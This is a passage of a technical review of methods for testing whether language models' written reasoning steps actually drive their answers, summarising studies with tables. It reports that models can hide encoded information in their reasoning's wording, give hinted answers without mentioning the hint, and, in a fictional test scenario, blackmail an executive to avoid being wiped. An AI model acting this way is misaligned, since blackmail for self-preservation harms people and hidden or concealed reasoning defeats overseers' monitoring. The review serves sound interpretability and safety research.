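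### Continuing, keeping or deleting the later steps

The result of a corruption test depends heavily on what happens to the steps after the false one. Lanham and colleagues let the model rewrite those steps, which measures the total effect of the change. Keeping the original later steps would measure the direct effect.

Some experimenters instead delete the later steps and ask for the answer immediately. Suppose the first step of the bakery chain reads "5 × 8 = 46" instead of "5 × 8 = 40", and nothing follows it. The model has to do the other three calculations without writing them out, so a wrong answer could come from the false 46 or from the missing steps. Corrupting the same step can therefore have a large effect in one experiment and none in another.

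### Decomposed questions

The way a model sets out its steps also matters. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three formats on 1,200 questions, using an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3. In the first, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, it split the question into subquestions and answered them all in one text. For example, it split the question of whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore into when each band formed, answered 1996 and 2004, and concluded that The Shins formed first. In the third, it answered each subquestion separately, without seeing the original question, and then combined the answers.

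The researchers put a mistake into one step and had the model regenerate the rest. They also ran a truncation test, scored here from 0 to 100.

| Format | Accuracy (%) | Answers changed by a false step (%) | Truncation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6 | 28.7 | 11.7 |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8 | 33.6 | 20.5 |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their steps when they break a question into subquestions. Writing the subquestions in one text tripled the effect of a false step on the answer but hardly changed the truncation score, so the model could still do without most of the steps.

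The format may also have made errors harder to correct. A list of short questions and answers leaves little room to point out that an earlier answer was wrong, and a model that answers each subquestion separately cannot check its answers against the original question. Some of the increase may therefore come from less checking rather than greater use of the steps.

### Which causal graph a model approximates

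Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, changed both the steps and the instruction, which they define as the task description, any worked examples and the wording of the question. They distinguish four causal graphs. In a causal chain, the instruction affects the answer only through the steps. In a common-cause graph, the instruction affects both the steps and the answer, but the steps do not affect the answer. In a fully connected graph, the instruction and the steps both affect the answer, and in an isolated graph, neither does.

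The tests of the steps replaced the numbers in a chain with random ones, or negated the last third of the statements in a logic problem, and then had the model answer from the altered chain. The tests of the instruction kept the steps fixed and either reworded the instruction or added a remark that suggested a wrong answer.

Random numbers in the steps cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K word problems from 74.2 to 1.8 per cent, while changes to the instruction made almost no difference. On sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, random digits in the steps lowered accuracy only from 78.2 to 76.4 per cent, but a suggested wrong answer lowered it to 22.8 per cent. Bao and colleagues classify the model's behaviour on the word problems as a causal chain and its behaviour on the sums as a common cause.

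Of the 24 pairings of four models with six tasks, 4 were classified as causal chains, 5 as common causes, 10 as full connections and 5 as isolated answers. These counts depend on a test of statistical significance, so they also depend on the number of questions. A suggested wrong answer lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 points on FOLIO, a set of 204 logic problems, and by 1.7 points on 600 problems from ProofWriter, another set, but only the ProofWriter drop was significant. With more questions, GPT-3.5 on FOLIO might have been classified as a full connection instead of a causal chain.

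The effect of altering the steps also depended on training. Mistral-7B's accuracy changed by an average of 20.4 points before any training as an assistant, 17.9 points after training on example responses, and 13.8 points after further training on human preferences. All these models are old, and none had the training that now produces long chains of thought.

### Reasoning models that continue after an error

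In February 2026, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata published *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, which tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used problems that all nine models had solved: 600 from mathematics competitions, 231 from science and 326 from logic. They stopped each chain of thought at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of its length, made a change, and let the model continue eight times. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

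They tried seven changes. Two put errors into the chain, one a false next step and the other an invented mathematical fact. The other five were a correct step written by another model, a paraphrase of the chain so far, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated chain.

Most of the models recovered almost every time, whatever the change. Changes near the start did more damage than later ones, and the smallest model was the easiest to mislead. On the logic problems, the researchers also inserted up to five false steps in a row, letting the model write a paragraph of its own between them. The table gives the accuracy of five of the nine models.

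| Model | After one false step (%) | After five false steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 45.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2 | 84.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0 | 88.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9 | 94.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.1 |

The chains often show how the models recovered. In one problem, the model had to find a two-digit number for which writing a 5 in front gives 12 less than nine times the original number. The inserted "fact" was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the problem and set up the correct equation.

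In unedited chains, about 15 per cent of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. The share rose sharply after a false step and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in chains that reached the right answer.

The false steps also made the rest of the chain longer, by 9 to 32 per cent in eight of the nine models. In those eight models, a correct step from the same outside writer added at most 14 per cent, and always less than the false step did. The models were therefore reacting to the error itself and not only to an unfamiliar style. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after either kind of step.

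Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the chain. QwQ-32B was robust on 97 per cent of problems when it continued chains begun by the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model was robust on 67 per cent when it continued chains begun by QwQ-32B.

### The reasoning horizon

In the second study, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked where in a chain a false step matters most. They made one step false, deleted everything after it and measured the model's confidence in the correct answer. They tested three ordinary assistants of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-Coder and Gemma 2) on 100 GSM8K word problems, 100 bracket-matching problems and 100 logic problems about invented categories.

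Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. Let M be the logit of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival, divided by a constant that makes different models comparable. The score of a false step is then

100 × (M with the true chain − M with the false step) / |M with the true chain|.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A score above 100 means a rival answer has overtaken the correct one. A negative score means the model became more confident in the correct answer after the change.

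On GSM8K the average scores were about 97 for Llama, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder and 61 for Gemma. The scores were much further apart on the logic problems, at 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma, although all three models answered at least 99 per cent of these problems correctly.

Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's negative score as a sign that the model already had its answer and the steps distracted it. The wording of the false steps might also explain the score. In their example, "Every wumpus is a zumpus" becomes "No wumpus is a zumpus". A step like that could make the model more likely to answer "False", which is the correct answer to some of the questions.

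They define the reasoning horizon as the position with the highest average score, excluding the first step. In their summary, it lies 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain, and later steps have little or even negative influence on the answer. Their individual results vary more. On the bracket problems, the horizon was step 9 or 11 of 12, depending on the model. On the logic problems, it was step 11 of 16 for Gemma but the last step for the other two models, leaving no steps beyond it.

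The design also makes the horizon hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can mean either that the model relied little on the step or that the earlier steps were already enough. A high score is also ambiguous. The baseline is the full chain, so the drop combines the effect of the error with the effect of losing every later step. Cutting the chain at the same point without putting an error in the last remaining step would separate the two effects.

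These results seem to conflict with those of von Recum and colleagues, who found that early changes did the most damage. The experiments' designs probably explain the difference. Von Recum and colleagues let the model keep writing, so an early error could affect more of the chain. Ye and colleagues made the model answer at once, and a false step near the end may state a wrong result that the model can simply copy. Scalena and colleagues, who altered numbers on either side of the commitment boundary, also found more damage from early errors, even though their model answered without writing more.

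### Ignoring an error and correcting it

If an answer stays the same after a false step, the model may have ignored the step, in which case the step had no causal effect on the answer. The model may also have noticed the error and corrected it, as a good reasoner should.

In the television example, the question gives the figure as 24 per cent, so a careful reader would have rejected the step that gave it as 20. The model's change of answer to 4.67 per cent counts as evidence that it used its steps, but it also means the model failed to check them. A model that caught the error would have answered 7.2 per cent and scored the same as one that ignored its steps. As models get better at checking, a low score therefore becomes weaker evidence about whether they use their steps.

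*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) has this problem. It rates the importance of a step by replacing it with a false one, letting the model continue several times, and counting how often the answer becomes wrong. It treats a low rating as a sign that the step may be redundant. But a model could recover from "5 × 8 = 46" by multiplying again, even if it could not solve the bakery problem without working out how many rolls there are. The step would then get a low rating although it was essential.

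When a model writes that a step is wrong and explains why, it has at least processed the step, and most of the recoveries that von Recum and colleagues quote are of this kind. Silent recoveries, which don't mention the error, are harder to classify. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed numbers in the solutions to word problems and read the continuations by hand to separate silent recoveries from those that mentioned the error. All three of their models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. In Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, most of the increase was in silent recoveries. If those models had ignored the number, the size of the error should have made no difference, so at least some silent recoveries must involve reading the step.

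*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) treats silent recoveries as failures. Han and colleagues placed a flawed argument at the start of the chains of twelve open reasoning models, on 7,186 problems. They call an output faithful only if the model points out the flaw wherever it departs from the argument, and the argument changes either the conclusion of the steps or the answer. About half the outputs failed, mostly because the model changed its position without saying why. The pass rate was 28 per cent in mathematics, 24 per cent in programming and 70 per cent in legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that models have to repair errors on problems with a single right answer, and often do so silently.

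The second requirement brings back the original problem. Suppose a model explains what is wrong with the argument and then reaches the same conclusion as before in both its steps and its answer. Under these definitions, its output still counts as unfaithful because neither conclusion has changed, even though the model corrected the error openly.

### Errors that the question does not expose

A model can catch the false television figure by looking back at the question. Errors that the question does not contradict are a better test of whether the model follows its steps. Yee and colleagues tested GPT-4 with three kinds of error. A copying error alters a number that appeared correctly earlier, as in the television example. A calculation error alters a number where it first appears in the steps, and a propagated error alters it there and again later. GPT-4 recovered most often from copying errors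 and least often from propagated ones. Recoveries in which it mentioned the error were much less common for propagated errors than for copying errors, while the rate of silent recoveries changed less. Yee and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of recovery have different mechanisms.

A model can catch even a calculation error by redoing the sum. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers began the model's chain with the false sum 3 + 4 = 6, and the model carried the error through to a total of $20. But in its response to the user, after the chain had ended, the model reworked the problem with 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct answer, $18.

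Three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 did this in 55 to 78 per cent of GSM8K cases and corrected the error within the chain in fewer than 6 per cent. Qwen3-4B corrected it within the chain more often, in 43 per cent of GSM8K cases.

These models might have ignored the chain and solved the problem from the question. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, leaving only the faulty chain. The 32-billion-parameter version of R1 still recovered in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent with the question visible. Unless it remembered the problem, it must have taken the numbers from the chain and redone the sum. Recovery also persisted on newly written problems, so memory is unlikely to explain it in general. But when the question is visible, the model can use either route, and the experiment does not show how often it uses each.

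Giving a model better steps can also help tell the explanations apart, because a model that reads its steps and corrects the false ones should benefit from true ones. When Bao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 perfect worked solutions, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.2 to 100 per cent. Its accuracy on the long sums did not rise, although it had been getting more than a fifth of them wrong, so the better explanation for those sums is that the model ignores the steps.

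Silent correction seems to be much rarer outside these experiments. Phan and colleagues found that, in unedited chains on GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter version of R1 reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5 per cent of cases and then gave the right answer in about one in nine of those. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports finding no silently corrected errors in unedited chains, except where the model had probably met the problem in training. This may be partly because models tend to make their own mistakes on problems that are hard for them, whereas experimenters insert errors into problems the models can solve.

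Results may differ for tasks based on a supplied text. In *GRACE* (2026), 49.5 per cent of the chains with at least one step that did not follow faithfully from the text still reached the correct answer. Among the examples, one model drew on outside knowledge and another partly corrected itself in a later step.

### Measurements inside the network

If a model detects an error without mentioning it, its internal activity may show this. Phan and colleagues compared a model's activity when it answered correctly after faulty chains with its activity after sound chains. They then strengthened or weakened the activity along the direction of the average difference. On GSM8K problems with an inserted error, strengthening it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77 to nearly 90 per cent, and weakening it lowered accuracy to just above 50 per cent. This is good evidence that some internal checking process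 contributes to the recoveries.

A difference in internal activity is weaker evidence without such an intervention. Von Recum and colleagues trained classifiers to tell edited chains from unedited ones, and the classifiers worked best on paraphrased chains, which contained no deliberate error. A classifier can therefore succeed by detecting a change in style.

A network can also carry information about an error without using it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe of the network's internal activity rated a wrong chain as more likely to be wrong than a right one about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a classifier given only the text. But changing the activity along the direction the probe found raised accuracy by at most 4 per cent, and a stronger change made the smaller model worse.

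## Paraphrase and filler tests, which change the wording or remove the content

When a false step changes a model's answer, the step's text has affected the answer, but its meaning may not have. The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated this distinction with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have meaning, but the pitch and loudness of the note break the glass. It would also have broken if she had sung different words at the same pitch and loudness, but not if she had sung the same words quietly.

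*It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske's account of a common view among materialists that brain events have both meanings and effects, but the meanings do not help explain the effects. Experiments on language models cannot settle whether that view is right, but they can separate the meaning of the steps from their wording, as the soprano example suggests. A paraphrase test changes the words of the steps and keeps their meaning. A filler test removes the meaning by replacing the steps with empty tokens, such as dots.

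### Rewording the first steps

Lanham and colleagues ran both tests in 2023, on the same model and questions as their truncation test. The paraphrase test checked whether the model hid useful information in its phrasing, where a human reader would miss it. They thought training might encourage this, for instance by rewarding correct answers and favouring short ones.

A language model reworded the first sentence of a chain of thought, then the first two, and so on. It did not see the question, which made it less likely to steer the text towards the right answer. The model that wrote the chain then continued from the reworded sentences and answered. On almost every task, its accuracy stayed about the same however much of the chain was reworded.

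Lanham and colleagues reworded only the early steps of each chain, because the last steps almost always state the answer and the model could simply repeat it from a paraphrase. The model therefore always wrote the end of the chain in its own words, and any code hidden in the original wording could have returned there. Their result is good evidence that the phrasing of the early steps did not produce the gain in accuracy, but they measured only accuracy, so individual answers may still have depended on that phrasing.

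### Paraphrase tests on reasoning models

Long reinforcement learning gives a model more opportunity to develop a code. For example, it could use a bulleted list for one result and a numbered list for another, then use the format later to recall the result. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, looked for such codes in an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Roger took 10,000 chains that had led to correct answers in mathematics and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them. He then trained one copy of the base model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, on the reworded chains and another copy on the originals. The two copies were about equally accurate on MATH, a set of competition problems. Copies trained to answer with no steps, or to count to 3,000 before answering, did badly.

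Roger estimates how much a code could have contributed to the results. If rewording destroyed at least a fifth of the code, it could account for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, whereas the steps as a whole added more than 50. Roger bases the one-fifth assumption on reading the paraphrases, which looked fairly standardised.

Anthropic repeated the procedure for Claude Opus 4.6 with 11,000 mathematics chains. It published the result in February 2026 in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety. Anthropic instructed the rewording model to reuse less of the original text than Roger's had. The copy that learned from reworded chains did about as well on the 2025 AIME competition as the copy that learned from the originals. Anthropic tested a version from late in training, not the final model, but expects the final model to behave similarly.

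These experiments test whether a model can learn to solve problems equally well with reworded steps, whereas Lanham's reworded a step and observed the effect on one answer. Even if the model can learn this, the original might still rely on phrasing that its retrained copy never uses. Roger chose retraining because rewording each paragraph while the model was still writing seemed to distract it. Just asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any rewording, lowered its accuracy by 7 per cent.

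Style can also affect training when there is no code. *Shape of Thought* reports that human-written solutions became better training material after a language model reworded them in a style closer to its own. A drop in accuracy after rewording would therefore have been hard to interpret, because an unfamiliar style could have caused it. The near-equal scores that Roger and Anthropic found are easier to interpret, at least for mathematics.

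### Dots in place of the steps

Dots could help a model even though they mean nothing to a reader. Attention lets later positions draw on earlier ones, so each dot after the question gives the network one more position where it can compute. If this extra computation were the whole benefit of a chain of thought, dots would work as well as sentences.

Lanham and colleagues replaced each chain with a row of dots, up to as long as the longest of the 100 chains for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on two, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text. For this model, the extra computation that longer text allows did not explain the benefit of written steps.

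The model might never have learned to use the dots. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small network of 34 million parameters to do so. One of its tasks was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, where each item is a row of digits and the digits are added without carrying. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items add up to 00, so the answer is "True". A written chain for this problem lists the sums of all six pairs, 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. Adding 27 to the fourth sum, 83, gives zero.

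The trained network reached 100 per cent accuracy on this task with dots in place of the pair sums. Networks that had to answer immediately failed, even with five times as many training steps. The network probably computes each pair sum at a different dot and then checks all the sums against the list.

The network learned to use the dots only because its training also included written chains that split the problem into independent parts. Chains in which later steps built on earlier results did not teach it to do so. Pfau and colleagues conclude that ordinary chains of thought are poor training for this kind of hidden computation.

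Dots also have a theoretical limit. A written "40" gives the model a partial result to continue from, but a dot is the same token whatever the network has computed, so extra dots allow more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. Pfau and colleagues explain that dots therefore cannot help a standard network with problems that need long sequences of dependent operations, such as deciding whether two points in a large graph are connected, although a long enough chain of thought can. If a model reliably solves large problems of this sort, its written tokens must carry information from one step to the next, though not necessarily the information a reader finds in them.

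### Newer models and filler

The finding that dots do not help is now out of date. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without filler between the question and the answer. With the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45 to 51 per cent on 907 fairly easy competition problems. Dots, "lorem ipsum" dummy text and stating the problem five times worked about as well. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to improve measurably.

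The gains were uneven, as these results on generated arithmetic problems show.

| Model | Immediate answer (%) | After counting to 100 (%) | After stating the problem ten times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |

Written steps still help far more than filler. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 per cent of the competition problems when it could reason at length, a gain of about 45 points, while filler added 6. Counting to 3,000 worked no better than counting to 300, so more filler would not have closed the gap.

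*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined how two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, process filler such as dots in tasks like adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to 72 per cent on additions of this kind and from 31 to 61 per cent on systems of equations. Dots, numbers and letters in order helped about equally, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help, as expected if the model uses the extra positions to process a question already in its input.

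The network's internal activity at the dots contained the intermediate results. A decoding procedure that was not given the correct values recovered them in 82 to 94 per cent of cases. To test whether the answer depended on this activity, Brauer and colleagues copied the internal states at the dots from one system of equations to the dots of a second, which had the same arithmetic but different intermediate values. The answer changed in 35 per cent of 409 pairs, and in 6 per cent it became the answer to the first system. Most of the changes were therefore errors, but the correct answer to the first system also became much more probable, which random damage would not explain.

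A row of dots can therefore help the network produce an answer without stating any premise. Ordinary sentences also occupy positions in the text, so part of their effect could arise in the same way. This matters for the causal condition because a step that helps only by giving the network room to compute causes the answer, but its content does not.

### Training on steps from other problems

Dots are an extreme case, because no reader would mistake them for reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on steps that looked like reasoning but belonged to other problems. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The steps, or trace, recorded a run of A\*, a standard search algorithm, listing each cell it considered or finished with, along with the estimated distances. Because A\* has exact rules, a program could check every trace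 a model wrote.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some networks learned from the correct trace for each maze, and others from traces shuffled between mazes. In both cases, each maze kept its correct path. The table shows results on new mazes of the same kind as the training mazes.

| Mazes | Traces in training | Correct paths (%) | Valid traces among correct paths (%) |
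|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | – |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| Without loops | Shuffled | 83.3 | 0 |
| With loops allowed | Correct | 56.2 | 81.1 |
| With loops allowed | Shuffled | 89.1 | 0 |

Networks trained on shuffled traces wrote out a search of a different maze, then gave the correct path through the maze they had been given. They did at least as well as networks trained on correct traces, and much better than a network trained on paths alone. When the training data mixed the two kinds of trace, accuracy fell at first as the share of shuffled traces grew, then recovered as that share approached 100 per cent. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the steps need to be consistent in form, but not correct.

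The result shows that a model can gain a great deal from steps whose content is unrelated to its problem, but not that every model uses its steps this way. A network trained on correct traces may follow them closely, even if one trained on shuffled traces learns to ignore their content because it was useless in training. Comparing the two networks' accuracy cannot reveal how either arrives at a path. To find out, an experimenter would have to change one network's trace and see whether its path changed.

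Valmeekam and colleagues also point to correct paths that followed invalid traces in networks trained only on correct traces. Among mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, nearly half the correct paths in the hardest group followed an invalid trace. But their checker rejects a trace for a single illegal move, so an "invalid" trace may still contain most of a useful search. A correct path after such a trace is weaker evidence that content doesn't matter than a correct path after a search of the wrong maze.

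### Combining rewording with a change of meaning

A paraphrase test alone cannot show that an answer depends on the content of the steps, since an answer that didn't depend on them would also stay the same after rewording. It needs to be paired with a test that changes the meaning, such as inserting a false step. Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* and counted how often the answer changed. They treated an unchanged answer after rewording as a sign of robustness and a changed answer after an inserted mistake as a sign of faithfulness.

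An experimenter learns more from both rewording a step and falsifying it than from either test alone. In the bakery problem, the experimenter could reword "5 × 8 = 40" as "the five trays hold forty rolls in all" in one run, falsify it as "5 × 8 = 46" in another, and let the model continue from each version.

| | Answer changes when the meaning changes | Answer stays when the meaning changes |
|---|---|---|
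| **Answer stays after rewording** | The answer depends on the content of the step | The model does not need the step, corrects the error, or uses the step only as room to compute |
| **Answer changes after rewording** | The answer is unstable, depends on both wording and content, or the paraphrase altered the content | The answer depends on the wording and not on the stated content |

If the model still answers £10 after the rewording but answers £14 after the false sum, that is the best evidence that its answer depends on the content of the steps. The evidence is stronger because £14 follows from the false sum. With 46 rolls, the bakery would have 21 left after its sales, which makes seven bags and £14. A change to £9 would show only that the false step had disturbed the calculation.

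If the answer is £10 in both cases, a filler test can help explain why. If the model also answers £10 when dots replace the steps, but not when it must answer immediately, the extra room to compute is enough to produce the answer. If it answers £10 with no steps and no dots, it can manage without either. Neither result shows what the model does when the real steps are present. A model that silently corrects 46 to 40 would also keep its answer.

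An answer that changes both when a step is paraphrased and when it is made false may just be unstable. Yeo and colleagues found that prompting the model to criticise and revise its own work made its answers change more often after mistakes, but they attribute this partly to a general tendency to change answers. Paraphrasing helps control for that tendency. If rewording changes 20 per cent of answers and a false step changes 25 per cent, most of the changes after the false step may have little to do with its being false.

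If the steps contained a hidden code, rewording them would change the answer even though changing their meaning did not. The same pattern would appear if some feature of the text affected the answer without encoding anything, as a soprano's note can shatter a glass whatever her words mean. A single case proves neither explanation, because answers also vary by chance. The experimenter therefore needs many runs, including some with no edit.

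### Imperfect paraphrases and content that works as a cue

Real paraphrases seldom change all the wording and none of the meaning, although the table is based on that assumption. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, the original chain concludes that "the only similarity" between light and sound is that both are waves. The reworded version says they are similar in being waves but differ in many fundamental ways. It omits the claim that this is their only similarity, and that claim decided between the options.

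A paraphrase can also change too little. If it always swaps numbered lists for bulleted ones and vice versa, a code based on the two formats survives in reversed form, and a model trained on the reworded chains can learn it. Roger tried to prevent this by imposing a standard style and adding some randomness to the rewording. A faithful paraphrase would not remove a code based on the choice of what to mention, because it mentions the same things.

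An answer may pass both tests and still depend on content in the wrong way. The simplest case is a model that copies an answer stated in the last step. Content can also work as a cue. Suppose a model has to name the composer of an opera and writes a step saying that Salzburg is famous for its chocolates. Mozart was born in Salzburg, so the remark might make "Mozart" more probable. Rewording the remark would preserve the effect, and replacing Salzburg with Bonn might shift the answer to Beethoven. The answer would then depend on the step's content, but a fact about chocolates is no reason to think that Mozart wrote the opera. On Smithies's reading, the cheerful thought in Boghossian's example of the depressive likewise calls a belief to mind without supporting it.

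## Measuring the effect of single steps

Most of the tests so far give one figure for a whole set of chains, such as the share of answers that a false step changed. To find out which steps in a chain an answer depends on, an experimenter has to score each step separately. As in corruption tests, the score depends on what replaces the step and on what happens to the text after it.

### Resampling from a step

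Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, replaced each sentence in a model's reasoning with something the model itself might have written. They had the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, and recorded the final answers. If the sentence influences the final answer, the two sets of answers will differ.

Some of the continuations begin with nearly the same sentence as before, so they show little about what happens without it. To exclude them, the researchers used a small language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. They kept only continuations whose first sentence was less similar to the original than the median pair in their data. Let Sᵢ be the original sentence and Tᵢ the sentence the model writes in its place. Let A be the final answer when Sᵢ stays, and A′ the final answer when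 the model replaces it. The score is

D[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ],

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, R:

D[P ‖ R] = Σₐ P(a) × ln( P(a) / R(a) ).

Suppose a model working on the bakery problem answers £10 in 90 per cent of runs and £20 in the rest when a certain sentence is kept, but gives each answer half the time when it writes something different there. The score is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the sentence made no difference to the answers, the score would be 0. A sentence that moves the model towards a wrong answer can score as high as one that moves it towards the right answer. Because the model rewrites everything after the sentence, the score measures the sentence's total effect, including any effect it has through later steps.

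Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. The model's answers to such problems vary from run to run, so a single sentence can affect which answer it reaches. On problems that the model almost always solves, most sentences would score close to zero.

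Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that reversed an earlier step, scored higher than sentences that contained a recalled fact or a calculation. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. But when Bogdan and colleagues forced an immediate answer before and after each sentence of the same chains, calculations shifted the answers most. Their explanation is that a calculation changes what the model would answer at that moment, but the model would have done the calculation anyway once it had settled on a plan.

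One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so at first the model was likely to answer 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 in binary and the leading zero does not count. In sentence 13 the model started to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

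Twenty chains are a small sample. The scores for calculations are also less reliable than those for plans, because a model that has to redo a calculation tends to write much the same sentence again, so few continuations pass the filter. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes noisy when fewer than about ten remain.

They also measured the direct effect of each sentence on later ones by blocking the network's attention to that sentence and recording how the probabilities of the words in each later sentence changed. These effects agreed only loosely with those found by resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling also includes indirect effects.

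### Ideas that come back

When a sentence is removed from its reasoning, a model may write the same thing a few lines later. If the bakery chain of thought no longer begins with "First find how many rolls there are", the model may note the price of a bag first and then turn to the number of rolls anyway. Resampling then gives the original sentence a low score, even though the model still used the idea.

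Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how hard it is to keep an idea out. They resampled from a sentence and searched the new continuation for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If that sentence was similar enough to the original, they resampled again from there, and so on until the idea stayed away. The number of rounds an idea survives is its resilience. They then computed the effect on the answer only from continuations in which the idea never returned:

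D[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

Macar and colleagues' main test was a fictional scenario in which a model acts as an email assistant at a consulting firm. The emails reveal that an executive called Kyle will wipe the assistant at 5 pm, and that he is having an affair. The researchers took 20 chains from each of four open reasoning models, using only chains that ended in blackmail. Many of these contained sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader could easily take for the motive.

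The sentences about survival had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Keeping them out hardly changed what the models did, with scores of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are rationalisations and do not drive the decision.

That may be true of the sentences without being true of the motive. The model has already read in the emails that it is about to be wiped, so a tendency to resist could affect what the model does whether or not it writes that tendency down. Macar and colleagues accept that their text-only method cannot settle this.

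The high score for plans also needs some caution. A model that is going to blackmail Kyle will usually write a plan to do so, so the continuations without such a plan are mostly those in which the model took another course, for whatever reason. Selecting these continuations would produce a large difference in outcomes even if the plan sentence itself had little effect. The ranking depends on this selection, since the scores for different kinds of sentence were fairly uniform without it.

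Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences from different sources into the chains and compared their effects. The sentences expressed doubt, ethical concern and the like. Some were handwritten, some came from other chains, and some were produced by the model itself when it was resampled at the point of insertion. The resampled sentences reduced blackmail much more than the others, in some cases by 100 per cent. Tests that insert foreign text, as most corruption tests do, may therefore understate how much a model's own steps affect its answer. The evidence from mathematics is less clear, because the model continued as though nothing had been inserted after 32 per cent of the resampled sentences but only 9 per cent of the handwritten ones.

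A chain of thought's influence on the answer can be spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues took chains from 40 multiple-choice questions where a professor's hint had led the model to a wrong answer, which it justified without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening of each chain into a version of the question with no hint, adding one sentence at a time, and had the model continue from each point. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no jump at any particular sentence. Scores for single steps would show little effect in such a chain, even though the chain as a whole biases the answer.

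In a further experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. Reasoning chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99 per cent of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the text before it had already determined the answer. For one résumé, a reminder in the chain that the question was only whether to interview the candidate made the model 7.5 percentage points more likely to say yes.

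### The True-Thinking Score

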